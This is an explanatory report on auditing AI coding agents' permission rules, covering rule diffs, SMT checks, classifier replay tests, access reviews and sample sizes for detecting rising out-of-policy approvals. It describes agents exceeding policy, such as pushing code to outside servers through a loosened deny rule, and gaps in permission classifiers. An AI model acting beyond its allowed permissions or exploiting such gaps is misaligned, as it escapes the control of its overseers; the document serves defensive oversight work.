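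A text comparison, or diff, goes further than a hash by listing the added, removed and edited lines. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) applies the idea to everything an agent has authority to do. In software, a bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. AgentRiskBOM lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval steps and logging, and records how independently the agent may act. Each release of the agent gets a new version of the inventory, and a program compares it with the previous one.

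To test this program, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format and made up to three random changes to each description, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. The program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. Every change altered a field that the program compares, so a lower score would have pointed to a bug. The test shows that the format can represent these changes, but not that the program would catch an undeclared change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the inventory depends on accurate declarations. They report no test with harmless edits, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

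AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score, but it would be premature for a company to use the scores to decide which changes to read first. When Dutta and Moharir scored the 13 agents with a second formula, the ranking was similar, yet only six agents (46%) received the same risk label under both formulas.

### Whether the new rules allow anything new

A text comparison doesn't work out how rules interact. Suppose the hypothetical company lets its agents use git, the program that most developers use to keep versions of their code. The command `git push` sends code to another machine, and `origin` is the customary name for the shared repository. In March, an administrator who thinks of the deny rule as protection for that repository adds its name to the rule:

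| | 1 January | 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `Bash(git *)` | `Bash(git *)` |
| Deny | `Bash(git push *)` | `Bash(git push origin *)` |

The diff adds one word to a deny rule and leaves the allow list unchanged. The longer pattern matches fewer commands, so the company denies less, though a busy reviewer could easily take the change for a clarification or even a tightening. An agent can now push the company's code to any destination not called `origin`, including a server outside the company, which the agreed policy forbids.

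A logical comparison finds this by asking whether any command is allowed now that was not allowed before. Write *O*(*c*) for "the old rules allow command *c*" and *N*(*c*) for "the new rules allow command *c*". A command is allowed if it matches an allow rule and no deny rule, so:

- *O*(*c*): *c* begins with `git ` and does not begin with `git push `
- *N*(*c*): *c* begins with `git ` and does not begin with `git push origin `

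A rule change grants new access if the new rule allows some command that the old rule did not. Here, such a command would begin with `git push ` but not with `git push origin `.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. Here it looks for a value of *c* that begins with the nine characters `git push ` and continues with anything that does not start with `origin `. One solution is `git push x`. A reviewer who wants a more telling example can add the condition that the destination is a web address, and the solver might then return `git push https://example.com/copy main`. The command proves the widening, and anyone can check it by hand against the two sets of rules without having to trust the solver.

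If no command satisfies the formula, the solver reports the formula as unsatisfiable. This is a stronger result than a clean sample because it covers every command the formula can describe, including those no agent has proposed.

The program then runs the same check in reverse, looking for a command that the old rules allowed and the new ones don't. It would have to begin with `git push origin ` without beginning with `git push `, which is impossible. The new rules therefore allow everything the old ones did and more. If neither search had found a command, the two versions would be equivalent, even if their text differed. If both searches had found one, each version would allow something the other doesn't, which often happens when someone reorganises a long list of rules.

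Cloud providers have used this method for years to analyse the rules that govern who may read or change stored data, whereas KYA and AgentRiskBOM go no further than comparing fields. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) cites a 2005 paper on the effects of policy changes and a 2018 paper on applying SMT to the access policies of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025), AWS has an internal service called Zelkova that uses automated reasoning to verify that policies meet security requirements and grant no unintended access. AWS has also released Cedar, which lets customers do a similar analysis themselves.

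For agents' approval rules, the hard part is writing a formula that matches what the software does. Claude Code and Docker's tool rank ask and allow rules differently, so each needs its own formula. The formula for Claude Code also has to reproduce how the software splits chains of commands. If it leaves out such a detail, the solver will correctly analyze rules that differ from the ones the software applies.

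Even with a perfect formula, a comparison has two more weaknesses. First, it misses faults that both versions share. Git accepts options before the word `push`, as in `git -C ../billing push`, and if the software matches the text as typed, both the January and the March rules allow this. Second, the formula leaves out what commands do. When a developer adds `Bash(python:*)`, the solver correctly lists `python a.py` as newly allowed, but its output doesn't show that a Python program can upload a customer list. A reviewer who doesn't know this will think the example is harmless.

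### Counting the new permissions

Nearly every useful rule change allows something new, so a company that runs logical comparisons will get many positive results. Eiers and colleagues therefore try to measure how much more one policy allows than another. Their tool translates the two policies into a formula and passes it to a model counter, a program that counts the formula's solutions. The counter builds a diagram in which each path represents a string that satisfies the formula, and counts the paths.

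One of their examples is a policy that was meant to admit three users of a data store. Two of the entries are complete identifiers, but the third is `AROAEXAMPLEID:*`. If identifiers have at most 20 characters, and each character is one of 66 letters, digits and punctuation marks, the 14 fixed characters of the third entry leave room for up to six more. The number of identifiers it matches is

66⁰ + 66¹ + … + 66⁶ ≈ 8.39 × 10¹⁰,

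or about 84 billion. Without the third entry, the tool reports exactly two. This is a good way to bring home what a star in a rule means, but the size of the number comes mostly from the assumed length. If identifiers could have 21 characters, the count would be 66 times as high, although nobody would have gained any access.

A real case shows how far counts can diverge from danger. In December 2021, AWS widened a policy used by its own automated support systems and inadvertently included `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read the contents of stored files. A bot that watches for changes to AWS's policies published the new text on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the actions and the possible requests in simplified versions of all three policies, assuming that names have at most 100 characters:

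| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Widened by mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues present this as a success for counting, because removing `s3:GetObject` lowers the number of allowed requests, while removing a harmless action such as `s3:DescribeJob` leaves it almost unchanged. They write that `s3:GetObject` increases permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their figures show an increase of only about 25%. The changes that AWS kept multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶, so an auditor who ranked the changes by count would have looked at the wrong ones first. A bot found the important change by comparing text, and people who knew what `s3:GetObject` does recognized the problem.

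Counting is more useful when it covers real requests instead of every possible string. Eiers and colleagues suggest adding to the formula a list of the users or files that actually exist. More simply, the hypothetical company could take the agent-proposed actions in last month's log that led to a prompt or a refusal, and work out what the new rules would have done with each. The 50,000 automatic approvals can reveal only a tightening, since the old rules already let them through. If the new rules would have automatically approved 300 of 2,000 prompted or refused actions, the reviewer has 300 concrete commands to look at. This misses anything that no agent has tried yet, so it complements the solver rather than replacing it.

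A company that finds a rule too wide may not have to rewrite it by hand. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a program that takes a policy, a limit on how much it may allow and a list of requests that must still succeed, then tightens the policy step by step until it meets the limit. For the Python rule, the list would contain the scripts the agent has needed. D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues have a similar aim for AWS policies in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*.

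### Which earlier version to compare with

Most tools compare the new rules with the previous version, because that is the version they have available. This comparison can easily miss a slow widening. Suppose a company keeps a fixed list of test commands and investigates a rule change if the new rules automatically approve at least 10% more of them. If the rules change once a month and the number approved grows by 9% each time, no change triggers an investigation. After a year, the rules approve 1.09¹² ≈ 2.8 times as many of the test commands as they did at the start. If the company instead compares each version with the starting rules, the increase reaches 19% after the second change and triggers an investigation.

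Dropping the threshold has limited benefit. A logical comparison with the previous version will report every widening, however small, but the reviewer still judges each one separately. Suppose a developer first allows `python scripts/summary.py`, later `python scripts/*`, and finally `python *`. The last two steps each look like a modest extension of an already accepted rule. Only a comparison with the fixed baseline shows that permission to run one script has become permission to run any program.

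The baseline has to stay fixed even when someone approves a change. If the company adopts the new rules as its baseline after each approval, it is again comparing each version only with the previous one. It is better to keep the January rules and store the approved differences beside them. The program can then leave those differences out of its daily alerts but still include them in the total.

KYA enforces a baseline of this kind for its risk weights, the numbers it uses to rate how dangerous an agent is. The software rejects any customer setting that is laxer than the platform's default, so no series of small changes can take a customer below it. However, the platform's own administrators can lower the default for everyone. Any fixed baseline has this weakness, so a company should give the right to change it to someone other than the people who find it inconvenient.

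A comparison with old rules also misses faults that the old rules already had. At the hypothetical company, 1% of automatic approvals were out of policy on 1 January, and a comparison with that day's rules will never reveal the faults that let those 500 approvals through. The company can look for them by comparing the rules with the agreed policy itself. If it can express a clause as a formula, such as "no `git push` to an address outside the company", the solver can look for a command that the rules allow and the clause forbids. This requires writing a specification, which comparing versions was supposed to avoid, but it may well be worth the effort for a handful of clauses about the most serious harms.

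### Changes that leave the rules' text alone

The assumption that rules are few and written down holds best for a company that keeps them all in one central file. Elsewhere, many rules are in developers' personal files. *Stop asking me* describes one developer who had collected more than 80. Fifty such developers would together have over 4,000 rules, mostly outside version control. A program can still compare them all, but it first has to collect them from every developer's laptop.

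A comparison of text would also miss the April widening at the hypothetical company, when an old wildcard began to cover a new tool that posts to outside websites. The program that Eiers and colleagues built addresses this by replacing each wildcard in the list of actions with the valid actions that match it before comparing two policies, so `s3:ListB*` becomes three named permissions. If the company expands its own wildcards every night, using the current list of tools from each server, the new tool will appear as new access even though nobody changed the rule. The company could catch the vendor's August change the same way by recording the software version and its default mode alongside the rules, but it would still miss changes to anything it does not record.

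Xiang and colleagues go further and leave the settings out of the comparison. They argue that access in a large system depends on several components, often run by different teams, and that some changes happen without the administrators' knowledge. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of a 2022 leak of confidential gun permit data. The administrators of a government website had restricted access to a workbook, but not to the sheets through which the public could reach the underlying data. Someone who checked only the workbook's settings would have found nothing wrong.

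P-DIFF, a tool built by Xiang and colleagues, infers the rules from access logs, which record who asked for what and whether the system allowed it. It represents the rules as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "allow" or "deny". An ordinary decision tree always gives the same answer to the same request, so it can't represent a directory that was open in April and closed in May. P-DIFF stores a history of answers at the end of each branch, so it can report when the answer changed. An administrator then decides whether anyone intended the change.

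P-DIFF detected between 86% and 100% of the rule changes in data from five systems, two of them from companies. Its precision averaged 89%, so about one in nine of the changes it reported was not real. When Xiang and colleagues gave the tool an improper access, it identified the rule change that had allowed the access in 85% to 98% of cases. An auditor who has found an out-of-policy approval in a sample could use a tool like this to trace the cause.

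Permission changes would probably be harder to detect for agents than for websites. P-DIFF detects a change when the log contains different answers to similar requests, so it needs a refusal from before the change and an approval from after it. Website visitors request the same pages repeatedly, but agents constantly write new commands. If no agent had tried to post to an outside website before April, the log would contain no earlier refusal to compare with the later approvals. Like a sample of past approvals, P-DIFF also can't reveal a permission until someone uses it.

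### Replaying test actions against a classifier

Logical comparison does not work when the rules are in plain language or a permission classifier makes the decision. Suppose an administrator changes "Do not send company data outside the company" to "Do not send confidential company data outside the company". The diff shows one extra word, but its effect depends on how a model interprets "confidential", and a solver has no formula to examine. A language model could translate each version into formal rules, a task related to the one studied in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), but the solver would then compare two translations, either of which might be wrong. With a classifier there may be even less to compare. Quadri acknowledges that KYA's hash does not catch a change in a model's behaviour when the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged definition.

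Defenders of machine comparison can reply that the company should compare the classifier's decisions instead of text. It would assemble a fixed set of test actions, record how the classifier decides each one, and rerun the set after every update. Anthropic did something similar when it retested its classifier on Apollo Research's attacks.

Suppose the hypothetical company collects 1,000 actions, of which the agreed policy allows 600 and forbids 400. On 1 January, the classifier lets through 17% of the forbidden ones, the same share as in Anthropic's own test on real cases of overreach. That makes 68 let through and 332 blocked. An update then has the effect that Anthropic reported after its repairs, so that the classifier catches half of what it used to miss and misses 2% of what it used to catch:

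| Forbidden test actions | Let through after the update | Blocked after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through before | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Blocked before | 7 | 325 | 332 |
| Total | 41 | 359 | 400 |

The update lowers the share of forbidden actions that get through from 17% to about 10%, but the classifier now permits seven actions that it used to block. The company would miss these if it looked only at the overall share, so it should compare the decisions action by action and read those seven. If several are uploads to outside servers, it can add a deny rule for such uploads and keep the benefits of the update.

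The results of 1 January are the fixed baseline here too. Suppose the company investigates only when more than five forbidden actions are newly allowed, and each of six successive updates allows four more. No update would trigger an investigation if it were compared only with the previous results, but comparison with the January results would trigger one after the second update, when the total reaches eight. After the sixth, the total is 24.

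Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, which complicates the comparison. Suppose 40 of the forbidden actions are borderline cases, each with a 10% chance of getting through on any run. Even if the classifier hasn't changed, an average of 3.6 of them (40 × 0.9 × 0.1) will be blocked on the first run and get through on the second. To tell this noise from a real change, the company has to run each borderline action many times. Over 20 runs, an action whose chance of getting through has risen from 10% to 30% will get through six times on average instead of twice. The company also has to do these repeated runs in January and save the results, because it may not be able to run the old classifier once the vendor has replaced it.

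The size of the set also matters. If an update loosens the classifier's treatment of 2% of forbidden actions, a random set of 52 (the number of real cases in Anthropic's test) has only a 65% chance of including at least one affected action. A set of 400 will almost certainly include some.

Each test has to contain what the classifier sees in real use. Anthropic's classifier typically erred by reading too much consent into the user's messages. A list of commands alone would never reproduce that mistake, so the company has to store the conversation that led to each command. It also has to get the classifier's decision without letting the command do any damage, for instance by running the test on a disposable machine with no access to real data.

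A fixed set of tests gradually covers less of what the agents do. The January set has no action that uses the posting tool added in April, so the company would learn nothing about that tool from a perfect result in December. The company can add new tests without changing the old ones, but a new test has no January decision to compare with. A person has to decide whether the agreed policy allows the action, because a program that compares versions can't.

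## The view that people should review permissions on a schedule

Suppose a sample of approvals shows uploads to an outside server, and a comparison of rules shows which change allowed them. The company still has to decide whether to keep the permission. If the uploads go to a new supplier that prepares the company's invoices, the company may want them even though the January policy forbids them. It should then amend the policy and leave the rule alone. Only someone who knows about the supplier can make that decision.

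The argument for a fixed date is that otherwise nobody has a reason to review the agents' permissions as a whole. The developer who saved the Python rule and the administrator who kept the vendor's new default each dealt with a single change. If the policy's owner has to go through all the permissions on 1 July, they will consider them together even though no single change looked alarming.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, a guidance page for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, says that only people can judge whether upcoming work requires a permission that no agent currently uses, whether anyone expected a recent change, and whether an agent's privileges suit its present role in the business.

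This knowledge can change a reviewer's decisions. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) studied a large European company's quarterly review of its employees' permissions, a study that Groll (2025) includes in his dissertation. One reviewer, the manager of two employees, knew that they had left the company and marked nearly all of their permissions for removal. Nobody had told another reviewer, a system administrator, that they had left, and he kept the four permissions that he was responsible for.

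### How an access review works

An access review, also called recertification, is a periodic check of whether people still need the permissions they have. The organisation first lists who can do what. In the review that Groll and colleagues studied, the list covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions in 13 application systems, which came to 71,464 decisions.

The organisation then assigns each entry to someone who should know whether it is still appropriate, usually a manager or the owner of an application. The European company had 855 reviewers, so each had about 84 decisions on average. Open Measure's *Line Manager Recertifications*, a description of the process, recommends giving reviewers the business context, the risks and any outliers along with the list.

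Each reviewer keeps or revokes each permission, and the organisation follows up with those who don't respond. At the European company, 4.8% of the decisions were still open when the review ended, for reasons such as illness and technical problems. Finally, the organisation records the findings, the dates, the corrections and a sign-off, so an auditor can later check that the review took place.

A review of agent permissions has to list more than the text of the rules. A reviewer who sees only `Bash(python:*)` can't tell what the rule has allowed, so the company should show the commands agents have run under it since the last review. The list should also include the tools each wildcard now covers and the default mode.

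Finding the right reviewer is harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises organisations for never certifying the permissions of "non-human identities", such as service accounts, access keys and agents, and proposes certifying them on the same cycle as people's. But NHIMG, a trade site on machine identities, warns that such identities rarely map cleanly to a human owner. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the user whose request starts the work from the operator, the organisation that chooses the tools, sets the policies and takes operational responsibility. The developer who saved the Python rule knows why it exists, but also benefits from keeping it. A security engineer knows that `python -c` runs any program, but may know nothing about sales summaries. A sensible approach is to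 ask both and let the owner of the agreed policy decide.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) cautions that having one AI agent act and another review gives weaker guarantees than dividing the work between two people. It also predicts that people could spend a lot of time managing permissions, which might lead the company to give the review to another agent. The company can instead have an agent prepare the list and a person review it.

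### What AWS recommends for agents

AWS combines automated analysis with human review because it expects automation alone to produce findings that nobody acts on, and manual reviews to happen too rarely to catch gradual change. It recommends an immediate alert whenever someone modifies an agent's permissions, a weekly review of automated findings in order of severity, and formal reviews as often as the agent's risk requires. Agents with broad permissions, write access to production data, or tools that change things need frequent reviews, though AWS doesn't say how frequent.

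It also lists five practices to avoid:

- reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident
- reviewing every agent equally often, whatever its risk
- reviewing by hand, without tools, when there are dozens or hundreds of roles
- treating automated findings as information instead of as work to do
- learning of a permission change only at the next scheduled review

This is sound advice, but AWS sells the services it recommends for each step, and the page gives no evidence of how well they work. The guidance also concerns permissions in Amazon's cloud, so a company could follow it exactly without reviewing the approval rules on its developers' laptops.

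One recommended analysis identifies permissions that no agent has used. This complements a sample of past approvals, but it would not flag the Python rule, because agents use that rule every day. A reviewer who saw that agents had run only a dozen scripts under the rule could replace it with a rule for those scripts.

### What current rules require

Companies that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Under requirement 7.2.4, which Microsoft reproduces in its guidance for customers, they must review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months. This was a best practice until 31 March 2025 and has been mandatory since, according to myctrl.tools, an online catalogue of security requirements.

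A separate requirement covers application and system accounts, which resemble agents more closely. Cloudaware's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges* gives the wording of this requirement, which lets each company set the review interval through its own risk analysis. But an agent on a developer's laptop often works under the developer's own account. In the six-monthly review, the company would then check whether the developer still needs access to the customer database, and it could pass without checking whether the agent is allowed to run any Python program.

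Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, but it sets no interval for reviewing permissions. Bladnirtech, a technology site, lists Article 14 among the duties that were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which Cobalt dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups.

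### Alerts, digests and full recertification

With alerts, a reviewer learns of each change as soon as it happens, while the developer still remembers its purpose and the company can reverse it before agents have used it much. But each alert shows only one step in a gradual widening of permissions. Frequent harmless alerts may also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many similar requests.

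A digest gathers many changes into one periodic message. AWS's weekly review of findings is similar, and AWS says it limits the backlog. A digest can put related changes side by side, so a reviewer might notice that they add up to a much broader permission. When those changes are months apart, a weekly digest would show them together only if it compared the current rules with a fixed baseline.

In a full recertification, the reviewer checks every permission, whether or not it has changed. This is the only one of the three that covers faults already present on 1 January, but it also takes the most time. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants spent an average of 22 minutes on 160 permissions, about eight seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the 4,000 rules that fifty developers might have between them would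 take about nine hours, but eight seconds is hardly enough to work out what `Bash(python:*)` allows. At two minutes per rule, the review would take 133 hours.

NHIMG prefers to limit the review to access whose risk has changed, such as new privileges or access to sensitive data. This saves much work, but an old rule that was too broad from the start may never be reviewed.

### How long a change waits

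If a company reviews its permissions on a fixed schedule and changes are equally likely at any moment, the average wait for a change to be reviewed is half the time between reviews. A weekly digest adds an average delay of 3.5 days, and a six-monthly review adds three months.

Suppose the hypothetical company's monthly total of out-of-policy approvals grows by 125 because permissions are widened once a month. If a review every six months finds and reverses all the widening since the last one, each widening lasts three months on average and produces 125 × 3 = 375 out-of-policy approvals. Twelve widenings a year produce 4,500. With *T* months between reviews, the yearly total is 12 × 125 × *T*/2 = 750*T*.

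| Form of review | Average wait | Out-of-policy approvals per widening | Added in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, handled after one day | 1 day | 4 | 50 |
| Weekly digest | 3.5 days | 14 | 170 |
| Monthly digest | half a month | 63 | 750 |
| Quarterly recertification | 1.5 months | 188 | 2,250 |
| Six-monthly recertification | 3 months | 375 | 4,500 |
| Yearly recertification | 6 months | 750 | 9,000 |

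Moving from a six-monthly review to a monthly one prevents 3,750 out-of-policy approvals a year, while moving from a weekly digest to alerts prevents only about 120. Reviewing changes more often does not reduce the 500 out-of-policy approvals a month, or 6,000 a year, that the company started with. A weekly digest with an occasional full recertification would therefore make more sense than alerts for everything.

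However, these totals count every out-of-policy approval equally. One upload of a customer list could do more damage than hundreds of undeclared software installations, so the company has good reason to keep immediate alerts for changes that give agents access to production systems or outside addresses.

### Whether reviews become a formality

The main objection to scheduled reviews is that reviewers approve nearly everything. At the European company, they kept 93.9% of permissions and removed 1.2%. Ten specialists surveyed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate and the 1.2% removal rate applied to the same company, reviewers would be removing only about one in 19 excessive permissions.

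That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 22.8% is an estimate about organisations in general, and a company that reviews its permissions every quarter may have removed most of the excess in earlier rounds. Still, Groll and colleagues found clear mistakes. They modelled each reviewer's decisions and looked for permissions that one reviewer had kept but that comparable reviewers, according to their models, would have removed. For one large application, this produced 33 suspicious decisions, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. The researchers set a strict threshold to get a short list, so the 30 cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

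Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found that the main difficulties were the number of decisions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. They then designed a new interface and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. The new interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

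Reviewers can do much better when they have the right information. Baumer and colleagues had 102 students review the permissions of an invented marketing department, half of which were excessive, using a written description of what each team did. The published averages imply that the students removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive permissions. However, the students faced no consequences for mistakes. In a real company, removing a permission that someone needs quickly disrupts work, and the reviewer alone gets the blame. A team leader who removes the Python rule, for example, will hear from the developer the same day. Wrongly keeping a permission usually goes unnoticed, and earlier reviewers share the responsibility.

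The delay is also longer when reviewers miss excessive permissions. If a reviewer removes an excessive permission with probability *r* at each review, independently of earlier reviews, removal takes 1/*r* reviews on average, and the average wait rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*r* − 1/2). With six-monthly reviews and an *r* of 50%, the average wait is nine months instead of three. In practice it may be longer, because a reviewer who has approved a rule once is likely to approve it again.

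### Permissions that expire unless renewed

The usual remedy is to let a permission lapse if nobody renews it. Open Measure tells organisations to define rules that automatically revoke access nobody has recertified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent's access should last only as long as the agent meets set measures of trust. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends issuing credentials only for the specific action an agent is about to perform. In Claude Code, consent to file edits already expires, but saved rules for shell commands do not.

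Expiry removes forgotten permissions without anyone having to notice them, but it works less well against permissions in daily use, which someone will want to renew. Any rule that produces out-of-policy approvals is in use, so expiry would probably do more to reduce what the company's agents could do than to lower the company's deviation rate.

A longer term also leaves an overly broad rule in force for longer. A rule that expires 90 days after someone saves it stays in force for the full 90 days, even if it was too broad from the start. A review of all rules every 90 days would reach it after 45 days on average.

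People can start to renew permissions automatically. The experiment by Baumer and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, because it varied which answer the software preselected. Students who started with "reject" removed an average of 77 of the 160 permissions, compared with 68 for those who started with no answer. They also finished faster and found the work less frustrating. But they did not choose more accurately. Of the permissions they kept, 22.9% were excessive, compared with 21.0% in the other group, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

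A developer whose agent has stopped working has a much stronger reason to click "renew" than these students had to click "accept". Asking for a written justification may not help. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed recalled a user who entered question marks in every required note.

Renewal is therefore likely to become a habit if the person who benefits from a rule can extend it with one click. The company could require a second person to renew broad rules, and offer that person a narrower version of each rule based on the commands agents had run. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns data policies that agents draft for people to approve, proposes limiting how many flagged changes an approver may act on in a given period and publishing the length of the queue. Too much work would then produce a visible backlog instead of hasty approvals. But when rules expire in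 a backlog, agents go back to asking about every command, which is what led developers to write broad rules.

The company can at least look for signs of careless renewal. A high renewal rate is weak evidence, since most permissions may well be needed. Very fast renewal is a better sign. The six students who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for all participants, although time spent was otherwise unrelated to accuracy. If a team leader renews 80 rules in a minute, someone else should review them again.

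## How many approvals must be sampled to see a slow change

If an auditor samples 299 approvals and finds no deviations, they can rule out a deviation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The hypothetical company has a harder problem, because its rate is already 1% and it wants to know whether that rate is growing. An auditor who samples two months has to decide whether the difference between two uncertain estimates is larger than chance would produce.

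The required sample size depends mostly on how long the company is willing to wait. Very few companies could afford to review enough approvals to detect a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the rate of out-of-policy approvals. If the rate keeps rising by that much every month, a sample of a few hundred approvals will reveal the increase after a year, but by then the agents will have made thousands of extra out-of-policy approvals.

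### Comparing two months

The calculations below use a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed and detects a real rise of the stated size 80% of the time (80% power). The test is one-sided because the company needs no alarm when its deviation rate falls. All the figures assume that reviewers recognise every out-of-policy approval they read.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons who plan clinical trials, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. For a one-sided test, the number of approvals to draw in each period is

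*n* = [1.645 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the deviation rates in the two periods and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. For 1% and 1.25%, the top of the fraction is (0.2454 + 0.1256)² ≈ 0.1376 and the bottom is 0.0025², so *n* is about 22,000.

| Time between samples | Rates to tell apart | Approvals to draw in each period | Reading time per sample, at one minute each |
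|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% and 1.25% | 22,000 | 367 hours |
| 4 months | 1% and 2% | 1,830 | 31 hours |
| 12 months | 1% and 4% | 334 | 6 hours |

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference quadruples the sample, as Hickey and colleagues point out. A sample of 22,000 is nearly half of the company's 50,000 monthly approvals. If the company only wants to know whether this month's total was higher than last month's, a correction for sampling without replacement reduces the sample to about 15,300, which would still take 255 hours a month to read.

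When researchers can't collect the required sample, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the largest sample they can collect. Suppose the company reads 60 approvals in January and another 60 a year later, when the deviation rate has reached 4%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, will detect a rise only about 5% of the time. Even if the January sample contains no deviations, the second sample must contain at least five for the test to detect a rise, and it will contain 2.4 on average. A sample of 60 is therefore nearly useless for detecting this trend, though it may be reasonable for checking whether the rate exceeds a tolerable 5%.

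The company can sample fewer approvals if it knows its starting rate well. Telford, in *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase* (1992), calculated how many missiles an evaluator has to test to detect a rise in the defective share from 15% to 40%, with a 25% false-alarm rate and 75% power. The evaluator needs six tests if the original share is known for certain, but two samples of nine tests each if both shares are uncertain.

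*Sample sizes required*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives the formula for comparing a sample with a known rate. If the company knew its January rate was exactly 1%, it would need about 790 approvals to detect a rise to 2%, instead of 1,830 in each of two months. The company won't know its exact rate, but it can draw one large sample in January and reuse it in every later comparison. If it samples 5,000 approvals from January, it needs about 1,000 from a later month to detect a rise to 2%.

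The formulas are less accurate when deviations are rare because they rely on a normal approximation. NIST recommends at least 500 items for that approximation when the deviation rate is 1%, so the figure of 334 is rough, and a cautious auditor would sample 500.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the company reads 1,830 approvals every month. It can compare each month with January, which gives it a fixed baseline, or with the month before. The choice makes no difference in the first month, but it soon matters a great deal. These are the chances that the test reports a rise:

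| Months since January | True deviation rate | Compared with January | Compared with the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 39% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% | 14% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 97% | 13% |
| 12 | 4% | over 99.9% | 11% |

The values in the last column fall because the monthly step stays the same while random variation in the samples grows with the rate. The company learns very little from a monthly test that has an 11% chance of raising an alarm when the rate is rising and a 5% chance when it isn't.

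Software for monitoring agents often uses an adaptive baseline, which changes as new data arrive. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes several methods that compare a summary of an agent's recent behaviour with such a baseline, and cites research in which monitors of this kind detected drift faster than static thresholds did. An adaptive baseline helps a company avoid an alarm each time its agents' ordinary work changes. But it also adapts to a slow rise in out-of-policy approvals, so a company that uses one should keep the January figures as well.

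A sample large enough to reveal big changes can still miss a slow one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor used 100 actions per agent and flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had altered, but their measured drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm limit. At the hypothetical company, the expected number of out-of-policy approvals per 100 rises only from 1 to 1.25 in the first month, which is too small a change to detect in a sample of 100.

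### Fitting a trend over several months

Instead of comparing two months, the auditor can draw a sample every month, fit a straight line through the monthly deviation rates, and test whether the line slopes upwards by more than chance would explain. For *m* monthly samples, the number to draw each month is roughly

*n* ≈ 12 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / [*b*² × *m*(*m*² − 1)],

where *b* is the monthly rise, here 0.0025, and *p̄* is the average deviation rate over the whole period.

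The factor *m*(*m*² − 1) is close to *m*³, so the monthly sample needed falls roughly with the cube of the number of months. At a fixed monthly sample, doubling the number of months doubles the total number of samples. It also doubles the distance between early and late months, and the precision of a slope depends on the square of that distance. Together, these give 2 × 4 = 8 times as much information about the slope.

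| Monthly samples | Approvals to read each month | Approvals to read in total | Extra out-of-policy approvals by the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,000 | 44,000 | 125 |
| 3 | 6,100 | 18,300 | 375 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 10,700 | 750 |
| 6 | 900 | 5,400 | 1,875 |
| 9 | 320 | 2,900 | 4,500 |
| 12 | 160 | 1,900 | 8,250 |

With two monthly samples, the trend test is the same as the two-month comparison. Going from six samples to twelve cuts the number of approvals to read each month by a factor of 5.6 instead of eight, because the average deviation rate is higher over the longer period and sample results vary more when the rate is higher.

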